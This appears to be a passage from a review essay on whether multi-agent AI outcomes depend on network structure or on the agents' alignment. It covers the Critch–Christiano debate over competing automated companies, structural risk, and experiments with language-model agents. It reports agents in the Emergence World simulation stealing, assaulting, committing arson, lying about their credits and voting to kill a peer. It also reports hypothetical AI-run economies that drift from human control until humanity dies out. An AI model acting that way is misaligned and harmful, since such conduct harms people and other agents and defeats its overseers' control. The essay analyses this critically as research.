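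The most detailed objection came from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, in the comments below the post. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he defined an AI system as intent aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants. Christiano pointed out that a company run by an AI aligned with the shareholders in this sense could also automate fully, join the web of trade and produce as efficiently as its rivals. Competition would explain why the company produces and invests so much, but not why it would stop handing the proceeds to its owners. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI would have good reason to secure some for the owners. He concluded that the companies in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary way.

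Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that competition can reduce it. In his example, a company's board at first meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct its decisions. These meetings slow the company down, so the board lets the AI act without them, even after the AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well. The boards of competing companies would all prefer to slow down together, but they fail to agree. The companies gradually move away from what people want, even though each AI follows its instructions.

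Christiano answered that a system is a central example of misalignment if it keeps its owners content with each decision while moving ever further from what they really want. Here the two disagree partly about what "aligned" means. Critch counts the AI as highly aligned because it obeys the instruction to speed up, while Christiano counts it as misaligned because obeying leads away from what its owners want.

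They also disagreed about how much a company loses by looking after people, and this is a question about the world. Suppose that a small company grows at a constant fraction k of the economy's growth rate, because it spends money on its owners or waits for their approval. By the time the economy has grown by a factor G, the company keeps this part of its original share:

share kept = G^(k − 1)

| Company's growth rate compared with the economy's | Share kept after 100-fold growth | Share kept after 10,000-fold growth |
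|---|---|---|
| 96% | 83% | 69% |
| 80% | 40% | 16% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% |

Christiano thought the cost was very small. In his example, an owner saves 95 percent of their income while the average is 99 percent. He estimated that the owner's share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the loss is about a third, as the first row of the table shows. Either way, the owner would be vastly richer in absolute terms. Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but thought that companies that ignored human values could gain a large advantage early on. If waiting for human approval halved a company's growth rate, the company would lose nine tenths of its share over a 100-fold expansion.

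Critch also argued that production might win because it is simpler to specify than human welfare, so the parts of rival societies that care only about production might cooperate more easily than the societies as a whole. Christiano asked for a concrete case and objected that American manufacturers who freely shared their methods with Chinese ones would lose money, so competition should drive them out. Critch replied that automated companies might negotiate better and agree on lower prices that benefit both sides. However, companies acting for their shareholders could make the same bargains.

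Another commenter argued that governments would step in. AI advisers aligned well enough not to lie about the danger would warn the leaders of the major powers that those leaders were about to die with everyone else. The leaders have the power to force a slowdown and are few enough to reach a deal. Critch was less confident. His personal estimate was at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would compete away their control over AI this century until humanity died out. The exchange contains no data that could settle the matter.

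*Thomas Larsen's Shortform* later restated the objection in general terms. If AIs are aligned with any human principals, they can compete on those people's behalf and then hand them the surplus, even without coordination. But this doesn't by itself protect people who own no shares and have no AI acting for them, so even perfect alignment with owners could leave many people with nothing.

Critch's concept is the best-known example of a structural argument about AI, but he thinks the agents matter too. His post compares the agent-focused and structural views to chemical and biological descriptions of the human body. An intervention based on the agent-focused view would give all the agents strong preferences against human extinction, while one based on the structural view would reduce competitive pressure. Critch calls both kinds of intervention valuable, "complementary, and arguably necessary".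 In the comments, he agreed that the story would no longer seem plausible if either the alignment failure or the coordination failure were removed or made much less severe. This is close to the joint thesis, because the harm depends on both failures.

### Different aims, the same weapons

An outcome can also stay the same whatever the agents want because agents with different objectives have reason to take the same action. This can happen even when the agents are free to act differently and none of them goes out of business. The standard example is an arms race between states that distrust each other.

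Suppose a state cares only about its own security and must decide whether to build a new weapon before it knows what its rival will do. The numbers are invented, and higher numbers are better for the state.

| | The rival refrains | The rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| The state refrains | 4 | 0 |
| The state arms | 3 | 2 |

The state most wants both sides to refrain. If it thinks its rival will arm with probability p, refraining is worth 4(1 − p) on average and arming is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, so arming is better when p is above 1/3. A second state wants conquest and prefers being the only one armed to both sides refraining. This swaps the 4 and the 3, and the state arms whatever the value of p. A third state, which wants the highest total for both sides and assumes that its rival cares only about security, arms only when p is above 5/6.

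If each of these states puts the chance at one half, the peaceful state and the aggressive one both arm, and an observer can't tell them apart by their weapons. Two peaceful states with this fear would both arm, and each would take the other's weapons as proof that the fear was justified. Each would get 2 when both could have had 4.

However, the third state would refrain in this situation, so the argument covers only some objectives. It also covers only some beliefs. When each state puts the chance below one third, the peaceful one refrains, so the result again depends on what the states want. Beliefs depend partly on objectives too, because a state that could prove its peaceful intentions would give its rival less reason to arm. The argument is therefore strongest when agents can't verify what others want, and it may fail when they can.

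### Structural risk

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the term "structural risk" for dangers of this kind. At the time, most discussion divided the risks of AI into misuse, where a person does harm with a system, and accidents, where the system behaves in unintended ways. They thought both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm. A structural perspective also covers how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, and how that situation affects the way they build and use the technology.

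Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence, which relies on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it possible to track submarines and missiles that had been safe from detection, a state might fear losing this ability and escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. AI would have made nuclear war more likely even though it worked as intended, nobody misused it, and it might play no part in the fighting. They add that it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is.

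They also mention a disputed explanation of the First World War. European armies depended on railways with interlocking timetables, which forced governments to decide about mobilisation quickly and all at once. Many scholars think governments acted largely from defensive motives and uncertainty, so the railways may have contributed to the war without anyone misusing them.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that in many such situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. As with the walking group, this claim covers a change in one agent but not a change in all of them. In the arms race, one state that becomes more trusting may put itself in danger, but both would be safer if they became more trusting together.

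Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of a fatal crash in 2018 shows how structure can work through people's choices. One of Uber's self-driving cars detected a pedestrian early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. This pressure helps to explain their decision but did not force it. Engineers who cared more about safety, or less about their careers, might have left the brake on. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that more engineers, or more capable ones, might have helped.

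*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* describes the idea as essentially the same as Critch's. Critch also makes the connection, in a story about a "flash war". Two countries deter each other by threatening all-out retaliation, and a faulty detection system reports an attack that never happened. In one version the system retaliates automatically, in another it misinforms officials who have orders to retaliate, and everyone dies in both. Critch accepts that better detectors would make this less likely, so the same event can be both an accident and a result of structure. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* likewise warns that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries.

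The remedies also depend on what people want. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend collective norms and institutions, and mention the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on gases that damage the ozone layer. Governments negotiated these agreements because their leaders saw something to gain. If the leaders' objectives had made no difference, governments could not have changed the structure this way.

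### Does safety depend on topology and not on alignment?

Bajaj and colleagues make the boldest structural claim about today's language models, that safety is "determined by interaction topology, not model weights". By topology they mean who sees whom, in what order, and how a system combines the agents' outputs. Elsewhere they write more cautiously that topology "primarily" determines safety. In their loan experiments, changing only the order of four agents could move the approval rate by up to 59 percentage points.

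One of the two claims in their paper is that a system made of safe parts can still be unsafe. The experiments support this well, at least if "safe" includes giving consistent decisions. The same model with the same four prompts and the same applications produced both a strict lender and a lenient one, so nobody could have predicted the approval rate from a list of the agents. Anyone who certifies agents one at a time will miss such differences. The evidence is incomplete, though, because the researchers did not show that each role was safe by itself.

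The other claim is that the agents matter much less than their arrangement, or not at all. An experiment that keeps the agents' aims fixed can't show this. Bajaj and colleagues argue that misaligned agents can't explain why results differed with the agents' order, because the same agents were used in every order. The agents alone can't explain those differences, but the order mattered only because the agents differed from one another. The Risk Manager's prompt favoured caution in doubtful cases, while the Consumer Advocate's emphasised access to credit.

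The paper is inconsistent about whether its agents shared a standard. It describes large swings "even when every agent is prompted to follow identical normative standards", but its appendix lists four roles with different priorities. The experiment shows what happens when agents with different priorities take turns. It did not test whether agents with a shared standard would do better, which someone who puts alignment first would want to know.

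Bajaj and colleagues answer the objection that better agents would solve the problem by arguing that scale and alignment change the strength of the effects but not their kind, so a chain remains sensitive to order and open to cascades however good its agents are. Their results for chains partly fit this, since both large models were still sensitive to order. But the effect was almost two thirds smaller than with the small model, and strength is often what matters in practice. The same kind of effect is a serious problem for a lender if swapping the agents' places moves its approval rate by 59 points, but can be ignored if the rate moves by a tenth of a point.

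Bajaj and colleagues' experiment with a judge contradicts the reply. With the small model, the judge approved nearly everyone, a failure they call functional collapse. With the large model, approvals still rose with credit scores. They write that the collapse comes from "insufficient model capacity", not from the arrangement itself. The larger model removed this failure altogether, which is a change of kind in the ordinary sense.

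They could answer that the large model's judge fails in another way, because the four agents no longer refine one another's opinions. The paper does list this as a weakness, but it also treats the influence of earlier agents on later ones as the main weakness of chains. If both influence between agents and its absence count as failures, every arrangement fails by definition, and no improvement in the agents could count against the thesis.

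There is even less evidence on alignment. The models differed in size and developer, but nobody compared a well-aligned version of a model with a badly aligned one in the same arrangement. The claim that alignment changes only the strength of the effects is therefore a conjecture.

Bajaj and colleagues want developers to test a system under different orders and voting rules, report how much its results vary, and disclose the arrangement they use. This advice is sensible if structure has any large effect, even if it doesn't decide the outcome whatever the agents want. But a lender that tested all 24 orders without changing any prompts would learn which order worked best for those four agents, but not whether rewriting the Risk Manager's instructions would have helped more.

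## Experiments that change the agents and keep the structure

The lender could find out by testing several versions of the prompts in every order. This crossed experiment can show how much the structure and the agents each matter, or that the question has no answer.

### Two crossed experiments

Suppose researchers run two types of agent, A and B, in two structures and record the share of tasks each group finishes. The numbers are invented.

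| | Agents A | Agents B |
|---|---|---|
| Structure 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Structure 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Changing the structure moves the result by 0.6 with either type of agent, and changing the agents moves it by 0.1 in either structure. Because the two effects are additive, it makes sense to compare them. Statisticians usually compare the squares of such effects, because these add up to the total variance, and by that measure structure accounts for 97 percent of the variation.

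Now suppose the experiment had come out differently:

| | Agents A | Agents B |
|---|---|---|
| Structure 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Structure 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Replacing agents A with agents B in structure 1 lowers the result from 0.9 to 0.3, yet both types of agent average 0.55 across the two structures. The structures' averages are also close, at 0.6 for structure 1 and 0.5 for structure 2. The best structure depends on the agents, so almost all the variation falls under J, the joint term in the formula for crossed experiments, and can't be attributed to structure or agents alone.

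The averages also depend on how common each type of agent is. If nine in ten groups consist of agents A, the average is 0.84 in structure 1 and 0.26 in structure 2, which makes structure look decisive even though the numbers in the table haven't changed.

In 1974 the geneticist Richard Lewontin raised this kind of objection to dividing the variation in a trait between genes and environment. He argued that any such division holds only for the range of genes and environments the researchers sampled. The same is true of the first table. The researchers could have compared structure 1 with a close variant in which agents A finish 0.88 of their tasks and agents B finish 0.78. The agents would then account for 96 percent of the variation, although they would still differ by only 0.1.

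### Twenty-two models in four arrangements

Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, argue that groups of AI agents are limited by how the agents are connected, not by how capable they are. They began with Moltbook, a social platform with 1.6 million registered AI agents, of which 174,458 were active in their data. On Moltbook, 93.5 percent of posts received no reply, and a few very active agents, or hubs, dominated the discussions that took place.

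To measure a group's cohesion, Lu and colleagues count how many discussions each member takes part in across the whole platform. They calculate the Gini coefficient of these counts, which measures how unequal they are, and subtract the coefficient from 1. A group of equally active members scores 1. If one member of a group of five takes part in 25 discussions and the other four take part in one each, the group scores 0.34. The average score was 0.41 on Moltbook, 0.52 on Reddit and 0.69 among people who wore proximity sensors at a conference.

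This comparison changes both the agents and the structure, since Moltbook differs from a conference in its design as well as its members. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which difference causes the low score. The conference figure is also doubtful, because the average group has 68 members even though the method supposedly counts only people within 1.5 metres of one another.

Lu and colleagues also simulated how a norm spreads among 100 agents. When 5 percent of the agents started with the norm, about 91 percent had it at the end if agents met in pairs, but under 2 percent did if they met in threes or fives. Starting with 15 percent raised the final share in threes to 97 percent. These simulations can't isolate the effect of structure because the agents' response rule also changed, although Lu and colleagues say only the structure did. In a pair, an agent had a 5 percent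 chance of adopting the norm from a single adopter, but in a group of three or five, it could adopt the norm only after a majority of the others had.

Their test with language models is closer to a crossed experiment. They ran 22 models from ten developers on a discussion forum, where agents with different personalities debated a proposed norm for eight rounds. The norm was to state one's confidence and number one's points when discussing technical topics. The agents met in groups of two, three or five, or in a star, where one agent joined every discussion. Each agent rated its support for the norm from 0 to 100, and those that ended above 50 counted as adopters.

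The cohesion score was practically the same for every model in a given arrangement. A script decided who joined which discussion, so no model could have changed the score, but Lu and colleagues present the similarity as evidence that the structural limit applies to all models. In a star of 100 agents, the hub joins 25 discussions a round and everyone else joins one. The score they report for this star is 0.34, as in the example above, and can be found by arithmetic alone. In pairs, every model scored exactly 0, but the measure applies only to groups of three or more. Lu and colleagues leave the score blank for a set of company emails that also contained only pairs.

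Under identical conditions, adoption ranged from about 0 with GLM-5 to about 1 with GPT-5.4. This is strong evidence against the fixing thesis, at least for these discussions. The cut-off may exaggerate the range, because a group counts as 0 if its members all end at 49 and as 1 if they all end at 51.

Lu and colleagues state the limiting thesis when they conclude that topology determines "which collective dynamics are reachable rather than which one is realised". To support it, they would need an arrangement in which some result never occurs, whichever model runs the agents. They don't identify one, and their results range from about 0 to about 1, so the structure can have excluded little. The cohesion scores can't provide the missing evidence, because they describe the arrangement and not what the agents did in it. The claim may still be true of other structures. For example, a norm can't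 spread between agents that never meet.

With 22 models and four arrangements, the experiment could also show how much the arrangement changed adoption and whether the effect was the same for every model. But the main statistical test compares cohesion scores in stars and groups of five, and the script had already determined those scores.

### A search on eight networks

In 2012 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had groups of 16 people search a map for the spot with the highest score. In each of 15 rounds, everyone picked a spot and saw the picks and scores of three neighbours. The eight networks differed in average path length, the number of links between two typical members. Groups with shorter paths, where news of a good spot travels faster, scored higher. An earlier simulation had predicted the opposite for difficult maps, because fast communication can make everyone stop exploring too soon.

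*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, July 2026) repeated the task with AI agents. It tested five types of agent on the eight networks at three levels of difficulty, with 20 maps for each combination, for a total of 2,400 games. One type used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Another used the same model with an extra sentence in the first round telling it to choose its first spot at random. Two were programs that estimate the map from the scores seen so far, and the fifth chose at random throughout.

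Without the extra sentence, the language-model agents picked the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 first choices, so sixteen agents learned the score of one spot instead of sixteen. Adding the sentence raised the average score by 9.44 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The best and worst networks differed by less than 3 points for any type of AI agent.

| Agents | Gain from the longest paths to the shortest | Groups that found a score of at least 99 |
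|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.7 points, within the margin of error | 25–54% |
| Language model with a random start | 2.3 points | 62–76% |
| Two search programs | 1.7 and 2.1 points | 91–99% |

The gains in the table come from multiplying He and colleagues' estimated effect of path length by the range of path lengths. The second column covers the three levels of difficulty.

The added sentence changed only the agents' response rule in the first round. Their objective stayed the same, since each agent's prompt still included the instruction to maximise its own total score. Like the random numbers that helped agents choose between two servers, the sentence made identical agents act differently from one another.

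He and colleagues found a significant network effect with the random start but not without it, and suggest that a shared starting point wastes the early rounds in which a good network would help. This would be an example of the joint thesis. However, finding a significant effect in only one group doesn't show that the two effects differ. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the difference between them is one to two times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

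The networks had no detectable effect on scores in the final round, while the sentence still made a difference of 6.53 points. By then, the agents had gathered in one part of the map, so seeing one neighbour was about as useful as seeing another. The average distance between two agents fell to two or three squares, compared with about ten in the human groups. The language-model agents also copied their neighbours more often than people did, and their copying was less strongly associated with high scores. He and colleagues think the agents tended to follow their neighbours without paying enough attention to those neighbours' scores.

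Lewontin's point applies to the comparison between the sentence and the networks. Every agent had exactly three neighbours in all eight networks, so the experiment didn't test groups with no links or with links between all members. A different sentence might also have had a smaller effect. He et al. say that ranking prompts against networks in general would require a broader crossed experiment. They also tested only one language model.

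### Emergence World

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) at the startup Emergence AI tested different models in the same simulated town, which they built with more than 40 places and over 120 tools. Ten agents live there for 15 days, each with a role such as scientist or engineer. They must earn energy to survive, and they can pass laws with 70 percent of the vote. The rules forbid theft, violence, arson and deception, but the agents have tools for stealing, punching and setting fires.

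In four towns, all ten agents ran on the same model, with a different model for each town. The fifth town used a mixture of the four models. The crime counts below come from Emergence AI's web page about the study, *Emergence World*, and the rest comes from the technical report.

| Model | Alive at the end | Crimes in its own town | Criminal share of actions, own town | Criminal share of actions, mixed town |
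|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Three of the ten agents survived in the mixed town. The company's web page lists 352 crimes there, but the report's counts for each agent add up to 237. Neither source explains the difference.

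Some of the differences between models are smaller than they appear from the crime counts. The Grok town lasted only about four days, so its agents committed about 46 crimes a day, the same rate as in the Gemini town. The GPT-5-mini agents broke few rules, but they did not do what they needed to survive, and all of them died within a week.

The results also depend on what researchers count as harm. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' statements against the town's financial records and found the most lies in the Claude town, though its agents had more time to lie than those in the towns that collapsed. In 18 confirmed cases, an agent that still had credits begged others for more by claiming it had none. The crime counts don't include these lies because they cover only punches, thefts and arson.

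If these results are reliable, the fixing thesis is false for this town, because the same rules led to full survival with one model and extinction with another. But the evidence is limited, because all the figures come from one run per town, which Akkil and colleagues chose as representative. They say they ran each town "several times" and saw the same general pattern in every run, but they don't report the number of runs or how much the figures varied. They have released prompts and logs from the representative runs, so others can check the counts but not the variation. They also used cheaper models instead of each developer's best, and say the results are not a ranking.

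Every town started with the same structure, so the experiment can't show how much structure matters. The towns also became less alike over time. The Claude agents added 32 articles to their constitution, the Gemini agents added 12, and the Grok and GPT-5-mini agents added none. By the second week, the Claude and Gemini agents were living under different rules they had written themselves.

The mixed town has attracted the most attention, but it provides only weak evidence that the Claude agents' behavior changed, let alone that they lost their guardrails. The technical report records three crimes in the two agents' 8,168 actions, all by the same agent, and the increase from zero to three comes from a single run. Emergence AI nonetheless writes that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" there, and the news outlet SAN reported that even a perfectly aligned AI will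 eventually unlearn its guardrails among aggressive agents.

Crime fell much more among the Grok agents, from 4.6 to 0.4 percent of their actions. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the influence of a law-abiding majority. Two Gemini agents committed 91 percent of the town's crimes and the other eight agents committed few, which fits that description. But elsewhere in the report, they describe the Claude agents in the same town as surrounded by a majority that often broke the rules. Peer influence could explain the change, but so could the roles of the three Grok agents or the fact that they had fewer other Grok agents to fight with. Repeated runs with the models assigned to different roles would help separate these explanations.

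In September 2026 the company released results from a second version with seven towns, in which it also exposed the agents to phishing and misinformation. Barkley (2026) reported in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that agents in one case accepted false information without checking it and voted to kill another agent. These results are also the company's own claims.

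### The beer game

The beer game offers better evidence on how agents and structure combine, because researchers have studied it for decades with people and recently with language models. Four players run a supply chain as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, the first three players order beer from the next one up the chain, and the factory brews its own. Orders and deliveries take several weeks. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players may not talk. Each week, every case in stock costs 50 cents and every case a player owes costs a dollar. All four try to keep their total cost low.

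In Sterman's experiment in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987; published as an article in 1989), customers bought four cases of beer a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. This was the only change in demand, yet factory orders rose to an average peak of 32 cases. Players first ran out of beer and then had far too much. Sterman had records of 48 games and analysed the 11 without serious bookkeeping errors. The teams' costs averaged ten times what they would have been under a simple ordering rule that used the same information.

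The rule for each week's order is

order = max(0, D + α × [S′ − S − β × L])

where D is the demand the player expects, S is the stock, L is the beer already on order and S′ is the player's target. The number α is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to correct at once, and β is the share of the beer on order that the player takes into account. Costs were lowest with α and β both at 1. Sterman fitted the rule to the players' decisions and found an average β of only 0.34. They mostly forgot what they had already ordered, so they ordered it again.

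A simplified example with one shop shows why counting beer on order matters. The shop wants 12 cases in stock, and each order arrives three weeks after the shop places it. Sales have just risen from four cases a week to eight, and the owner correctly expects them to stay at eight. The first three weekly deliveries are still four cases each. α is 1 whether or not the owner counts beer on order, but the target includes that beer only if the owner counts it.

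| Week | Stock, if the owner counts beer on order | New order | Stock, if the owner forgets it | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 12 | 8 | 24 | 0 |
| 7 | 12 | 8 | 32 | 0 |

Both owners have the same objective and face the same delivery delay. The first makes one large order and then has a steady stock. The second keeps ordering extra beer until the earlier orders arrive, ends up with 32 cases, stops ordering, and runs out again in the twelfth week.

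Neither owner can avoid the shortfall that the delay still causes. In each of three weeks, the shop sells four more cases than it receives, so restoring the stock takes 12 extra cases whatever the ordering rule. Even the careful owner's order jumps to 20, and a wholesaler who doesn't know why may mistake it for a lasting rise in demand. The structure makes some extra ordering necessary, but the ordering rule determines whether it grows into repeated shortages and gluts. Sterman likewise attributed the swings to the interaction between the players' decisions and the structure of the game.

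Better information helps people only partly. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) found that the swings persisted even when every player knew the distribution of customer demand. Letting players see one another's stock reduced the swings but did not eliminate them, according to the summary in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025).

Language models let researchers replace the players in a supply chain game without changing the supply chain. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) points out that researchers can't reliably measure or control how each human player reasons. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) ran the game with several models and compared them with teams from 12 student cohorts. When the agents shared no information, many older models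 had costs about ten times those of the students. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70 percent. Qwen-3 4B, a small model trained to reason, cut them further, by more than 65 percent.

Long and colleagues call the choice of model the most important influence on performance. That ranking depends partly on which models they tried. Two of them, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases, and including such models makes the choice of model look more important. Agents running Qwen-3 4B also needed improved prompts, shared data and limits on what they could order to reach the best result, a cost up to 80 percent below the students'. One limit was a fixed budget, which stopped an agent that had run out of stock from placing a huge order.

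Average results could also be good even when individual runs differed widely. With identical customer demand, the same model ordered differently in each run, and the differences grew from the retailer up to the factory. Long and colleagues call this the agent bullwhip. In the ordinary bullwhip effect, orders vary more from week to week at each step up the chain, whereas here they vary more from run to run. Both effects have the same kind of structural cause, because each agent has to react to the previous agent's unpredictable orders and adds its own variation.

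These results conflict with Chopra's conclusion, based on tests of the beer game and the fishing game, that better reasoning doesn't fix coordination failures. In Long and colleagues' experiments, more capable models removed most of the excess cost with no change to the supply chain. The results are compatible with Chopra's other finding, that a different way of sharing information made orders steadier among agents. Long and colleagues also found that older models could perform well when a central program gave them selected information. Newer models probably need this help less, in which case the value of the central program depends on which model runs the agents.

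## Predicting a group from measurements of single agents

Long and colleagues ran whole supply chains to learn how a model would behave in one. Questioning a single agent and calculating the group's behavior from its answers would take less computation. In principle this can work, because the formula for the probability of a run depends only on the response rules, the structure and a starting state.

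The method has three steps:

1. Describe a situation to the agent, ask for its decision perhaps 200 times, and record how often it gives each answer.
2. Repeat this for every other situation the group could put the agent in.
3. Use these probabilities in place of the agents, either in a simulation or in an equation.

Predicting a group from measurements of single members rarely works with people, who remember the last question and may act differently outside the laboratory. But a language model given the same prompt and settings draws its answers from the same distribution each time. The simplest equations for predicting the group are mean-field equations, which assume that each agent responds to the average state of those around it.

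### The majority force

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, applied this method to agents choosing between two meaningless options, such as the letters "k" and "z". (*Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.) One agent at a time sees a list of the others' current choices and says which option it wants to support. The agent has no memory, gets no reward for agreeing, and isn't told in the prompt to follow the majority.

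If N_A of N agents support option A and N_B support option B, let m = (N_A − N_B)/N. The group is evenly split when m is 0 and unanimous when m is 1 or −1. For nine of the ten models tested, the probability that an agent chooses A was close to

P(m) = ½ × [1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β is the majority force. An agent with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large β always joins the majority. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against small majorities.

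Suppose that 55 of 100 agents support A, so m is 0.10. If β is 1.2, the next agent chooses A with probability 56.0 percent. This is slightly more than A's present share, so the majority tends to grow. If β is 0.8, the probability is 54.0 percent and the majority tends to shrink. The group stops drifting when the probability of choosing A equals the share that already supports it, (1 + m)/2. This happens when

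m = tanh(βm)

For β = 0.8, only m = 0 solves the equation, because tanh(x) is smaller than x for every positive x. For β = 1.2, m = 0 is still a solution, but any small majority grows until m is about 0.66 or −0.66, with 83 percent of the agents on one side. The behavior changes at β = 1.

Full agreement requires a stronger majority force. In a unanimous group, an agent still picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β), so N agents produce about N × e^(−2β) dissenters. This number is below one only if β is greater than ½ × ln N, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Even large groups agree quickly above this threshold, but below it the expected wait for full agreement grows exponentially with group size.

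For most models the majority force also weakened as groups grew, so at some size it fell below the threshold. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia estimated these limits:

| Model | Largest group likely to agree |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Over 1,000 |

The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a lower bound because the researchers tested no larger group. The figure for GPT-4 Turbo is uncertain because they timed only one run with 1,000 agents. Miscounting does not seem to explain the weaker models' trouble, because the models differed little on simple counting tasks.

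The researchers compare these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that informal human groups hold together up to about 200 members. The comparison is weak because, as ScienceAlert points out, people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, while these agents only read a list of choices. De Marzo told the site that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place" but do not show that agents can already work together on complex tasks.

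The majority force weakens as groups grow, so a response measured in a group of ten doesn't predict how a group of 500 will behave. The researchers had to measure β again at each group size.

### Groups stuck on an answer their members disfavour

Most real options mean something, and models usually favour one of them. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions on topics such as the environment and social justice. They added a bias h to the formula:

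P(m) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. An agent that sees an even split then chooses the favoured opinion 69 percent of the time, and a group that starts evenly split ends with about 99 percent support for it. But m = tanh(β(m + h)) has another stable solution, in which 94 percent of the agents support the disfavoured opinion. A large group reaches this solution if more than about 71 percent of its agents start with that opinion. If h is 0.3 instead, the second solution disappears and the group settles on the favoured opinion from any starting split.

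Both patterns appeared in groups of 50 copies of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the groups always ended up supporting renewable energy. When it was between gender self-identification and biological sex classification, evenly split groups moved to self-identification, but almost all groups that began with 90 percent favoring biological sex classification stayed with that position.

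The researchers then tested whether the formula could tell such cases apart. For each model, they took 20 pairs of opinions and started ten groups per pair with 95 percent of the agents holding the disfavoured opinion. The formula correctly distinguished the pairs on which groups stayed with that opinion from those on which they returned to the favoured one. According to the fitted values, groups could get stuck on the disfavoured opinion for about 60 percent of the pairs with Gemini and 30 percent with ChatGPT.

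A temporary intervention can also have a lasting effect. When the researchers added 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification to a group of 50, the group adopted that position and kept it after the 35 agents left. The researchers warn that "small numbers of adversarial agents" can do this, but the added agents made up 41 percent of the enlarged group.

In this study, a "misaligned" group is one that supports the opinion its members disfavour, whatever people think of that opinion. The results are good evidence that conformity can override a model's leaning, but they don't show that groups tend towards views people would reject. They also show that response rules and structure aren't always enough to predict an outcome, since groups that are identical in both can end up on opposite sides depending on where they start.

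### How group size changes a bias

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), agents meet in random pairs. The two agents choose one of two words at the same time, then see each other's choice. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. Agents are told to maximise their own points, which gives them no reason to prefer either word in itself.

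The agents remember their last five meetings, so the response rule must cover every possible memory. Each meeting has four possible outcomes, because each of the two agents can choose either word, so there are 1,365 possible memories, counting the shorter ones that agents have at the start. Flint and colleagues read the probability of each word from the model's output for all 1,365. They could then simulate thousands of agents without querying the model again, and they report that the simulations closely match groups of real language-model agents.

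With four models and eleven pairs of words, they found that groups could strengthen a bias, create one or reverse it:

- Copies of Llama 3.1 slightly favoured "Mexican" over "American" on their first choice, and groups settled on "Mexican" more often than that preference would suggest.
- Copies of GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups usually settled on "African".
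- Copies of Llama 3.1 favoured "straight" over "gay" on their first choice, but groups of six or more usually settled on "gay".

The usual test of a model's bias is to ask it once, with no history, which measures only one of the 1,365 probabilities. An agent might lean towards a word on its first try but give it up more readily after a mismatch, and this test would miss that.

Larger groups were more predictable. The share of GPT-4o groups that settled on "African" rose from 60 percent with three agents to 72 percent with ten, 98 percent with 100, and practically 100 percent with 1,000. In a small group, a few early chance matches can fill most agents' memories with the same word. In a large group, chance matches on different words mostly cancel out, so the response rule's built-in tendency determines the result.

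The mean-field equation describes an unlimited population, in which chance plays no part. If x_k is the share of agents with memory k, then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents that lose memory k through a new meeting, and the second counts those that acquire it. The equation also explains some failures to agree. For Llama agents choosing between "less" and "more", it shows that agreement on either word is unstable, and large simulated groups did remain divided.

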